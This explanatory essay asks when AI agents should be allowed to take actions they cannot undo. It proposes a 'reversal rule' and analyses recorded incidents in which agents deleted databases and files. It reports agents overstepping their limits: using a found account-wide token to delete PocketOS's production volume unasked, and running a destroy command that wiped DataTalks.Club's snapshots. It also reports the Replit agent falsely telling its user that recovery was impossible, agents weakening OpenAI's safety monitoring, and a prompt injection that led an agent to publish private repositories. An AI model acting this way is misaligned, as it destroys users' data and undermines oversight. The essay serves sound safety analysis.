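# When should an AI agent be allowed to do what it cannot undo?

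## What does it mean for an agent to cause a state it cannot undo?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, call other software and send messages to people or other agents. This definition follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Some of an agent's actions cause a state that the agent cannot undo. For example, an agent may have permission to delete a storage volume but not to restore one. Whether to allow such actions is partly a question of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, and partly a question of which mistakes people can tolerate.

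An agent acts by making tool calls. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions and produces a structured request, such as one to lock a customer's account. The software around the model executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to decide its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so both a harmless lookup and a payment count.

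Most outside systems check a credential before carrying out a request. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder exercise certain permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository, and a grant as the policy decision that gives that permission.

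The principal is the party whose authority is in question. It can be a person, an organisation or a program. In Okta, a service that companies use to manage logins, principals can be users, groups of users or client applications. A single tool call can involve several principals, which Surapani and colleagues arrange in five layers: the human user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the service at the far end that executes the request. The person who asked for a task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the credential may all be different parties. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a system to establish whose authority a call exercises, as well as which credential it carries. A description of an action as reversible should likewise say who can reverse it.

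### The action set

An agent's action set is everything its tools and credentials let it do, whether or not anyone intended it. It is often much larger than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has logged in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant can also use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. They cite a report of an attack that exploited this kind of excess access, in which a malicious instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

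An agent can also do more than its list of tools suggests. Agents that run in the cloud often inherit what *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls ambient authority, meaning access that comes with the environment, such as keys and tokens in environment variables. An agent whose only tool runs shell commands can find such a key and use it on a service that nobody listed. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, is even less limited. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, points out that such an agent can take any action a human could take with a computer and a browser.

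An agent can also do damage within its action set without breaking a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported milder cases from their own work, in which agents did more than asked while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use. To limit such damage, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing on how people might lose control of AI systems, advise deployers to consider every action that a point of access could enable, and then restrict the permissions to use it.

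### A right to lock without a right to unlock

If a customer-support agent can lock an account when it suspects fraud but cannot unlock one, it has an asymmetric permission, which is the right to cause a state without the right to reverse it.

This is easy to set up in real systems. Okta's *Permissions* catalogue has separate permissions for suspending a user's access, restoring it, unlocking users who have been locked out, and permanently deleting users. An administrator who builds a custom role can include any one of these without the others. Okta also offers a bundle of all of them, and for some permissions it recommends granting related ones too, but the catalogue entry for suspending a user lists no such recommendation. A company that wants fraud stopped quickly might well grant an agent only the permission to suspend, perhaps deliberately, so that someone who tricks the agent cannot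 use it to reopen a frozen account.

Suppose the agent misreads an alert on a Friday evening and locks the wrong customer out. Ten minutes later the customer sends proof of identity. The agent now has the information it needs to correct the error, but it cannot restore the customer's access. It can open a ticket for an administrator, who may see it on Monday.

### Three reasons for having no way back

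A one-way door is an action after which a given principal cannot get back to the earlier state. Locking the account is a one-way door for the agent but not for the administrator, who can unlock it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also defines exact restoration relative to a principal. It requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the lock has touched nobody outside the company, the agent fails only the second requirement, because it needs the administrator's help.

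Other actions cannot be reversed by anyone. Deleting the stored copy of an email does not make a customer who has read it forget what it said, and as Waghmare and Sufi put it, no backup can undo a disclosure. This is easy to miss because the command itself often has an opposite, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences: reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. IMDA adds actions that create obligations, such as entering into a contract or a sale.

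Some actions become irreversible because the means of undoing them is lost. A company can restore a deleted database while it has a backup, but not after someone deletes the backup or the provider discards it after thirty days. Unlike a mistaken email, then, the same delete command with the same arguments can be recoverable one week and final the next, depending on what has happened to the backup. The agent may itself cause this loss if it can delete the backups as well as the data.

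One mistake can involve all of these. The wrongly locked-out customer needs the administrator to unlock the account. If the company purges locked accounts after a month and nobody has answered the ticket by then, the administrator can't unlock it either. And if the customer needed the account to pay a bill on Saturday, unlocking it later doesn't let them pay that day.

### The reversal rule

The reversal rule is a proposal that *an agent may take an action only if the agent itself also holds reversal authority over it*. Reversal authority means both the permission and the practical means to restore the state that existed before the action, though in practice actions can be undone to different degrees.

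A little notation makes the rule exact. Let *R(p, a, s)* stand for the claim that, once action *a* has changed state *s*, principal *p* can bring *s* back with the authority *p* still has at that point. The last condition is there because an action can destroy the authority needed to reverse it, as when an agent removes its own administrator rights. For an agent *g*, the reversal rule is:

*g* may do *a* in *s* only if *R(g, a, s)*.

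The more familiar policy, "allow only reversible actions", asks for less:

*g* may do *a* in *s* only if *R(p, a, s)* for at least one principal *p*.

Because the agent is one of the principals, any action that passes the reversal rule also passes the familiar policy. An action that another principal can reverse but the agent cannot passes only the familiar policy.

| Who can bring the earlier state back? | Example | "Allow only reversible actions" | The reversal rule |
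|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It can both lock and unlock the account | Passes | Passes |
| Only someone else | An administrator must unlock the account | Passes | Fails |
| Nobody any longer | The backups are gone | Fails | Fails |
| Nobody, ever | A customer has read the email | Fails | Fails |

The reversal rule is therefore distinctive only in the second row of the table. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable for a support agent to lock accounts that only an administrator can unlock has a reason to reject the rule, even if they are very cautious about deleting backups.

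Both policies are necessary, but neither is enough on its own. Waghmare and Sufi stress that a reversible action may still do serious harm before it is reversed, and they distinguish reversibility from severity and authorisation. A company can also satisfy the reversal rule in two opposite ways: by removing the agent's ability to lock, or by giving it the ability to unlock, which enlarges its action set.

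Current practice mostly follows the familiar policy. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine risk and treats it as a property of the action. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but an email to an outside party is harder to take back. IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business-automation company, scored every type of internal IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos lets its agent handle the low-severity, fully reversible tickets, which make up 60% of the total, without an engineer. Neither this scoring nor the standard labels on tools specify who would undo an action. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author mark it as read-only or destructive, but Waghmare and Sufi observe that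 these labels do not directly specify an inverse operation or the authority to restore. Software that enforced the reversal rule would have to get that information elsewhere.

### How common are such actions?

In the best-known measurement, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build on its models. Of these actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

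This is useful evidence that most of what agents did in late 2025 and early 2026 was routine, but I would not conclude much more from it.

Whether a call counts as irreversible depends on whose ability to undo it the classifier considers, so a call that locks an account could be classified either way. Waghmare and Sufi had the same difficulty when they catalogued 536 tools and put 115 of them, or 21.5%, in the least recoverable of five classes. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance. Only 75 ratings matched the draft catalogue and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who can perform the recovery. Their 21.5% is a share of available tools, while Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of calls made. Both figures can be roughly right if agents mostly read files and only occasionally send messages.

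The mix of work in Anthropic's sample also lowers the figure. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers keep version histories that make most edits easy to revert. If every irreversible call fell outside software engineering, the rate among the remaining calls would be about 1.6%. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. If a coding agent makes 198 revertible edits and a support agent makes two calls, one to read a ticket and one to email the customer, only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible even though one of the two agents has taken an irreversible action.

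Anthropic classified each call in isolation, but some losses come only from a sequence of calls. Suppose an agent deletes a backup while the live database is intact. That call looks recoverable because anyone with access can make a new backup. The agent then deletes the live database, which also looks recoverable when classified on the assumption that a backup exists. Together, the two calls destroy the data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns more generally that agents can chain actions in unanticipated ways and turn minor errors into major operational problems.

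Even a perfect count of irreversible actions would leave out the size of the loss. Expected harm depends on how often an agent takes an irreversible action, how often that action is a mistake, and how much harm each mistake does. The 0.8% figure covers only the first of these. In Anthropic's tally, an email with the wrong delivery date and the deletion of a clinic's only patient records would each count as one call. Anthropic acknowledges that a single error can have significant consequences, and that it could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

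## What happened when agents took actions they could not reverse?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on a volume, a unit of disk storage, rented from the hosting company Railway. PocketOS and Railway both published accounts of the deletion, so one can be checked against the other.

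### One request to Railway

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The agent found an API token, a credential that lets programs send instructions to a service, on the user's machine. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, so it worked on every project in every workspace open to that account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production database, the one real customers depend on. Railway's system checked the token and ran the deletion, as it would have for a company's own deployment script. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database.

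The customer's account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the day after the deletion. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment a company uses for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. To get past the problem, it deleted a volume in nine seconds. The token it used was in a file unrelated to the task, and Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains.

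These details rest on Crane's word, as does the agent's explanation, which the post quotes at length. When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. That may be right, but a language model can give a plausible explanation of an earlier action even when that explanation doesn't describe what led to it. The request is better evidence, and both Crane and Railway reproduce it.

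Even if the agent meant to delete a staging volume, it could not have undone the deletion, because Railway's API deleted staging volumes just as permanently. Confusing the two environments made the loss much worse but did not change who could reverse it.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, though he concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have stopped this call. But as he describes them, the narrower tokens do not restrict which actions the holder can take within their scope. A token created to manage domains in the production project could still have been used to delete that project's volumes.

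### Forty-eight hours for people, none for programs

Had someone at PocketOS deleted the same volume by clicking through Railway's dashboard, the company would have had 48 hours to change its mind. Railway (2025) introduced this undo window in August 2025, before which every volume deletion was final. The window did not extend to `volumeDelete`, which went on removing volumes at once. For eight months, therefore, the same customer could delete the same volume in two ways, and could reverse only one of them. In the notation of the reversal rule, with *s* as the state before deletion:

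*R(customer, delete through the dashboard, s)* held for 48 hours.

*R(customer, delete through the API, s)* never held.

An audit that listed "delete a volume" as a single reversible action would have been correct for people but not for agents, which Abdelwahab says tend to work through the API.

The backups also seemed to be gone. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old, and Crane pointed out that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the API call triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups off site for every customer, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost.

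Crane knew none of this on the Saturday. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restarted from the three-month-old copy. Its customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

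Railway restored the data on the Sunday. Both sides confirmed to ABC News that this happened 30 minutes after Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Railway has not said which copy it used. Abdelwahab's account implies an off-site copy, while Cooper's statement to ABC mentions both user backups and disaster backups.

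The restoration took half an hour, and nearly all of the delay came before it began. Crane's posts don't make clear when Cooper first heard. In the Saturday post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and also complains that he had not responded in public. In a later post, Crane says Cooper stepped in the moment he found out.

PocketOS belongs in the earlier table's row for cases where only someone else can restore the state, although for two days it looked to the customer as if nobody could. The agent could not restore anything, even though it already held the most powerful kind of token a customer could create. Crane, who had full access to the account, could not reach the off-site copies either, so giving the agent more of his authority would have made no difference. Restoring the database also did not undo the disruption to the rental businesses on Saturday morning.

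### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway gave the API the same undo window as the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API are now soft deletes, which hide the data first and remove it 48 hours later. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

Customers can now reverse a deletion themselves for two days, whereas before only Railway's staff could reverse it, if they chose to look for a copy. Agents may be able to do the same. Abdelwahab writes that instant undo now exists in the API, and if the token that deletes a volume can also restore it, an agent that notices its mistake in time could correct it alone.

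He is less convincing about Railway's official connection for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol. He writes that its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the PocketOS agent did not need an official connection, because a key it found on the machine gave it ambient authority.

The new 48-hour window also covers only deleted volumes, not data deleted inside a volume that still exists. In May a customer posting on Railway's support forum as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. A single database command had destroyed the bookings, customer list and financial records of an active business. According to the answer pinned as the solution, Railway could not help because the volume was intact and it could not roll back individual database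 commands. The customer was left trying to reconstruct the data from the database's own log of changes. The post mentions no AI agent, but any agent that can log in to a database and change its structure could send the same command.

### The customer who was told no

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) explained that the database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer then deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete` and asked whether Railway had any copy from before 20:40 UTC on 13 April. This post, too, doesn't mention an agent.

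A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, as its documentation warned. The 48-hour window for undoing a deletion through an emailed link applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

Two weeks later Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up their own. If that was already true on 13 April, a copy of this customer's data may well have existed. The thread does not show whether anyone looked for it. The two deletions appear to have been identical, and the outcomes may have differed because of which Railway employee handled the request and how hard they tried.

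Anyone who consulted Railway's documentation in April 2026 would have classified `volumeDelete` beforehand as an action nobody could reverse. PocketOS's deletion turned out to be reversible, but it would still have been wise to act on that classification, because a customer can't count on a copy that a provider keeps for its own purposes and hasn't promised to anyone.

### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

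Another customer had the same luck with Amazon Web Services (AWS) two months earlier. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Its production database was deleted on the night of 26 February 2026, and news of the incident spread in March. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

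Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a different website with Terraform. Terraform is a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a state file, which is its record of everything it manages. Its `destroy` command removes whatever the state file lists. The loss took several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of his existing infrastructure and started building it again.
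2. He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent worked, he copied over an archive from the old computer that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked it and put the old file in place of the current one, which he did not notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way of removing the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

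The old state file listed the production platform. The command deleted the platform, its database and the automated snapshots that should have protected the database.

Each of the agent's steps is hard to fault on its own. Replacing a state file is easy to reverse, and the same `destroy` command would have removed little or nothing of value if the newer file had been in place. A count of single calls, such as Anthropic's, would miss this kind of sequence.

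Grigorev could see in his AWS account that a backup had run at two o'clock that morning, but he could not open it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff then found a snapshot on their side that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev writes that AWS recovered everything, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He is the only source for these events, but he has little reason to slant them in his own favour and does not appear to. He calls the incident his fault and reports that Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, which he declined to do to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

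AWS staff, not Grigorev or the agent, had the authority to reverse the action. The agent's command had removed the copies that Grigorev could otherwise have used.

### When the user could restore the data

In the best-known case of 2025, an AI agent deleted the database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building with it. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform for writing and running software. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When the deletion happened that July, Lemkin had a way to undo the damage but believed he didn't.

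Replit has a feature called rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out at the time that Replit's introductory documentation already said rollback covered database changes.

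SaaStr calls the agent's false answer deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, which would explain the answer without any intent to mislead. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, but this is Lemkin's account, and The Stack notes that he did not publish the whole sequence of events.

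The agent probably could not have rolled back its own deletion. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, in the version current in May 2026, describes a procedure in which the user selects a saved state, reads a warning and confirms. Knowledge of an undo feature can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Masad described a one-click restore of the entire project, but Replit has since separated test databases from production ones. A rollback now restores the test database only if the user ticks an option, and the production database has a separate restore procedure.

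Lemkin could reverse the deletion, but he didn't realize this at first because he had asked the agent, which wrongly told him he couldn't. An agent that has just deleted something by mistake may also be wrong about how to recover it. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also recovered his files. In November 2026 he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which stores earlier versions of each file and was out of Claude's reach.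 That detail comes from one small outlet, though it fits the other report.

If this is correct, Claude's lack of access kept it from repairing its mistake, but also from deleting the older versions along with the current ones. The agent at DataTalks.Club had no such limit, and it deleted both the database and its snapshots.

Cross also mentions a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, after its user had told it to change only a test copy. The cause was a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder open the contents of another. Mistakes in a test copy can normally be undone by copying the original again. But if the copy contains a junction that leads back to the original, an agent working inside the copy can delete the original files too, and the owner then needs another copy to recover them.

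| Incident | Who could bring the data back? | Could the agent have done it? | Which case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user, through rollback | Probably not | Only someone else |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AWS staff | No | Only someone else |
| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 (no agent mentioned) | Nobody, according to Railway's support | Not applicable | Nobody any longer, unless Railway had an off-site copy |
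| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Railway's staff | No | Only someone else |
| 48,000 project files, September 2026 | Anyone with another copy | Only if it could reach that copy | Depends on whether another copy existed |
| William Baude, November 2026 | The user, through Dropbox | No, according to Cross | Only someone else |

All of these are deletions, but agents can also damage the safeguards around them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

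### Would either policy have stopped them?

The reversal rule, if enforced, would have forbidden the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and those that hit Lemkin and Baude, since the agent seems to have lacked the means to restore what it deleted in all four cases. The policy of allowing only reversible actions would have let the agents delete Lemkin's database and Baude's notes, because both men could get them back. Anyone who relied on Railway's documentation when applying that policy would have forbidden the PocketOS call. At DataTalks.Club, the outcome would have depended on whether the person applying the policy realised, as Grigorev did not, that `terraform destroy` would delete the snapshots too.

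It is a large assumption that rules for an agent will be enforced. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent already had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Those instructions were text for the model to read, and Railway's system had no information about them and did not check them.

The rule would have prevented four bad deletions, but it would also have prevented every useful deletion that an agent could not itself reverse. We can't tell whether the rule is a good one without knowing how often such deletions go wrong.

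### Why the cases give no rate

Publicised failures cannot show how often agents make mistakes, because nobody counts the deletions that went well. Suppose that agents wrongly deleted five databases in a year and that all five made the news. The error rate would be one in a thousand if agents deleted 5,000 databases that year and one in ten million if they deleted 50 million, but the news coverage would be the same. Anthropic's sample provides a total but no count of mistakes.

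The cases are not a fair sample of outcomes either. The data came back in all four cases whose outcome is known, but publicity may help to bring data back. ABC counted more than 6.8 million views of Crane's post, and he dealt with Railway's chief executive. The customer who had made the same call eleven days earlier posted on a support forum and was told that the data was gone. Two cases cannot prove that the attention made the difference, but they are enough to make the recovery rate in famous cases a poor guide to the rate in obscure ones.

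Some kinds of harm are also much more likely than others to become public. Someone who loses their own database notices within minutes and has every reason to complain about the vendor. When a company's agent sends confidential records to the wrong person, the company has good reasons to keep quiet, and the person the records belong to may never find out. The table lists no action that was impossible to reverse, but because of this uneven reporting, that isn't evidence that such actions are rare.

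Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors of their own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost the data but doesn't mention the recovery, although the entry dates from more than a week after AWS had restored the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records "significant data loss" and no restoration. *Incident 1424*, the entry on DataTalks.Club in the separate AI Incident Database, does mention that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot. A researcher relying on the OECD's summaries would count two permanent losses, although both owners got their data back.

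## What counts as undoing an action?

PocketOS got its database back after two days, but by then its customers had worked through a Saturday without booking records. Whether Railway's staff undid the deletion depends on how much of the earlier state has to return. The strictest answer comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planning researchers call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly the state that existed before it.

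### Reverse plans

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work this definition out in STRIPS, a simple language for planning problems. STRIPS describes the world with facts that are either true or false, and a state *s* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Running *a* in *s* gives a new state:

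*a*[*s*] = *s*, minus the facts that *a* deletes, plus the facts that *a* adds.

An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one fixed sequence of actions, π, can always run after it and always undoes it:

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s* for every *s* in *S* in which *a* can run.

Faber and colleagues call π a reverse plan.

Suppose a support agent has a command that sets an account's status to "suspended", whatever the status was before. If the account was active, setting it back to active reverses the suspension. If the account was still waiting for an identity check, the same plan would give an unverified user access. An administrator who remembers the old status can reverse either suspension, but no fixed plan reverses both, because the command overwrites the old status. Either restricting the command to active accounts or saving the old status first would solve this. In STRIPS, a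 formal language for describing planning problems, an action can be uniformly reversible across all possible states only if its effects involve only facts that appear in its preconditions.

Undoing an action can also take far more steps than doing it. In the test problems that Faber and colleagues built, a single action deletes every fact. Restoring *n* facts takes *n* actions in a fixed order, because each fact after the first needs the one before it. Rebuilding by hand what `terraform destroy` removed at DataTalks.Club would have followed the same pattern, since a network has to exist before a server can be placed in it.

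It is also not always easy to find out whether a reverse plan exists. An assistant with 40 tools, like the GitHub one described earlier, has about 10¹⁶ possible ten-step sequences, even if each tool could run in only one way. Deciding whether an action has a reverse plan of manageable length that works in every state is NP-complete, so no known method finds such a plan quickly in every case, although a proposed plan is quick to check. The problem seems to get harder when the plan has to work only in states that meet some condition. In tests by Faber and colleagues, a program that used a shortcut for the "every state" version handled problems of up to 150 facts within 20 minutes, while a more general program in the same language ran out of time at seven facts.

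These are worst cases, and some reversals are obvious without a search, such as using `unlock` to reverse `lock`. Finding a way to undo an action is harder when it takes a combination of tools. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that uses declared relations between tools to work out such a combination before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect the recovery steps before approving the call.

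Under the planning definition, *R(p, a, s)* in the reversal rule holds if principal *p* can build a reverse plan from actions *p* is still permitted to take. The same action can therefore have a reverse plan for an administrator but not for an agent. For example, an agent that removes its own administrator rights cannot restore them itself, because having those rights is a precondition of every action that would restore them.

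But the definition ignores how much work the reversal takes, so a reverse plan of 200 steps counts the same as a plan of one step. It also covers only the facts in the model. If the model doesn't include who has read a message, sending the message and deleting it counts as a return to the earlier state.

### Cancelling for a fee

Many useful reversals fail the planning test. Cancelling a flight, for example, usually costs money, but most travellers would still say they had got out of the booking.

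Database researchers faced this problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one, so if the last change fails, the database discards the others too. A long transaction holds resources that shorter ones are waiting for. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each small transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

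Take a trip with a flight (*T*₁), a hotel (*T*₂) and a train (*T*₃), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ cancel the flight and the hotel. If the train booking fails, the full sequence is:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The failed train booking leaves nothing to cancel. The saga cancels the other bookings in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as a hotel booking depends on the date of the flight. If the flight cost $400 and the airline keeps $60, the traveller ends up with no trip and $60 poorer. The saga has worked as intended, but it has not restored the earlier state.

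Compensation therefore needs someone to judge that the final state is acceptable, and the traveller is not the only person affected. While the saga held the hotel's last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest. Cancelling frees the room but does not bring that guest back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that cancellations can also fail. If the hotel cancellation goes through but the airline's system is down, the traveller is left with a flight and nowhere to stay.

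### Five classes or four

Waghmare and Sufi put exact restoration and compensation on one scale, from R0 for actions with no effect to R4 for irreversible ones. A few months earlier, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) had proposed four classes of action for agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task.

| Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery requires | Example | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
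|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a database table that can be dropped later | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking someone's access | None |
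| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice | Sending a file to an outsider | Irreversible |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration described earlier. An audit log may supply the full record of the earlier state, but it does not let the principal write that state back or keep outsiders from seeing the change. Saving a copy can move an action into R1 if the save is confirmed before acting, unless the action is a disclosure.

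The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put anything deliberately delivered to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails. A correction is good enough when an email gave the wrong venue for a dinner, but it doesn't help when a medical record went to the wrong address. Both emails go through the same tool, so any single class assigned to that tool will be wrong for one of them. The more cautious class therefore makes sense wherever nobody checks the content.

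Zhai and colleagues also use "idempotent" in an unusual way. Their formula is the standard one, that doing an operation twice has the same effect as doing it once, but they also say that such actions leave the world unchanged, which does not follow. Locking a customer's account twice has the same effect as locking it once, but the customer is still shut out. Anyone who used the formula to sort tools would therefore wrongly classify the lock as harmless.

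The most important difference for the reversal rule is R3, the class where Waghmare and Sufi put actions that only an administrator can reverse. Zhai and colleagues have no separate class for these actions because they ask whether an inverse action exists, not who can perform it. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to access, credentials and availability in R3 as a matter of policy, so locking an account is R3 even if the agent can unlock it. Because R3 contains both actions that pass the reversal rule and actions that fail it, an auditor can't apply the rule from the class alone.

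The deletion at PocketOS shows how the same call can change class. Going by Railway's documentation in April 2026, `volumeDelete` was R4. But Railway's staff recovered the data, so in hindsight the deletion was R3. Customers can now restore a deleted volume themselves for 48 hours, so deleting a spare test volume might qualify as R1. Deleting a live database would presumably stay in R3, because it would still take the service down.

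### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues use their classes to decide how far an agent should back up when its instructions change. Suppose an agent has researched venues, drafted a budget and emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user now asks for an outdoor barbecue. The agent could cancel everything and start again, but the research is still useful. Their rule has three steps:

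1. Go through the agent's past actions and find the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions.
2. Undo or compensate for that action and everything after it.
3. Make a new plan from that point and keep all the earlier work.

They tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks (planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report) of 12 to 15 steps each. The main experiment ran DeepSeek-V3 144 times per method. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5 by comparing the agent's account and its simulated emails, bookings and payments with the revised instructions.

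| What the agent did about the revision | Mean quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Rolled back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carried on under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 |

Rolling back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as restarting and discarded roughly a fifteenth as many steps. The saving is believable, but much of it comes from the design of the test. The revision always arrived straight after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicted it, so the earliest conflict was also the latest action, and rolling back undid only about one step. Zhai and colleagues did further runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, delaying the revision until the agent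 had taken all such actions. Rolling back then discarded 2.10 steps and restarting discarded 7.67, a clear but much smaller advantage.

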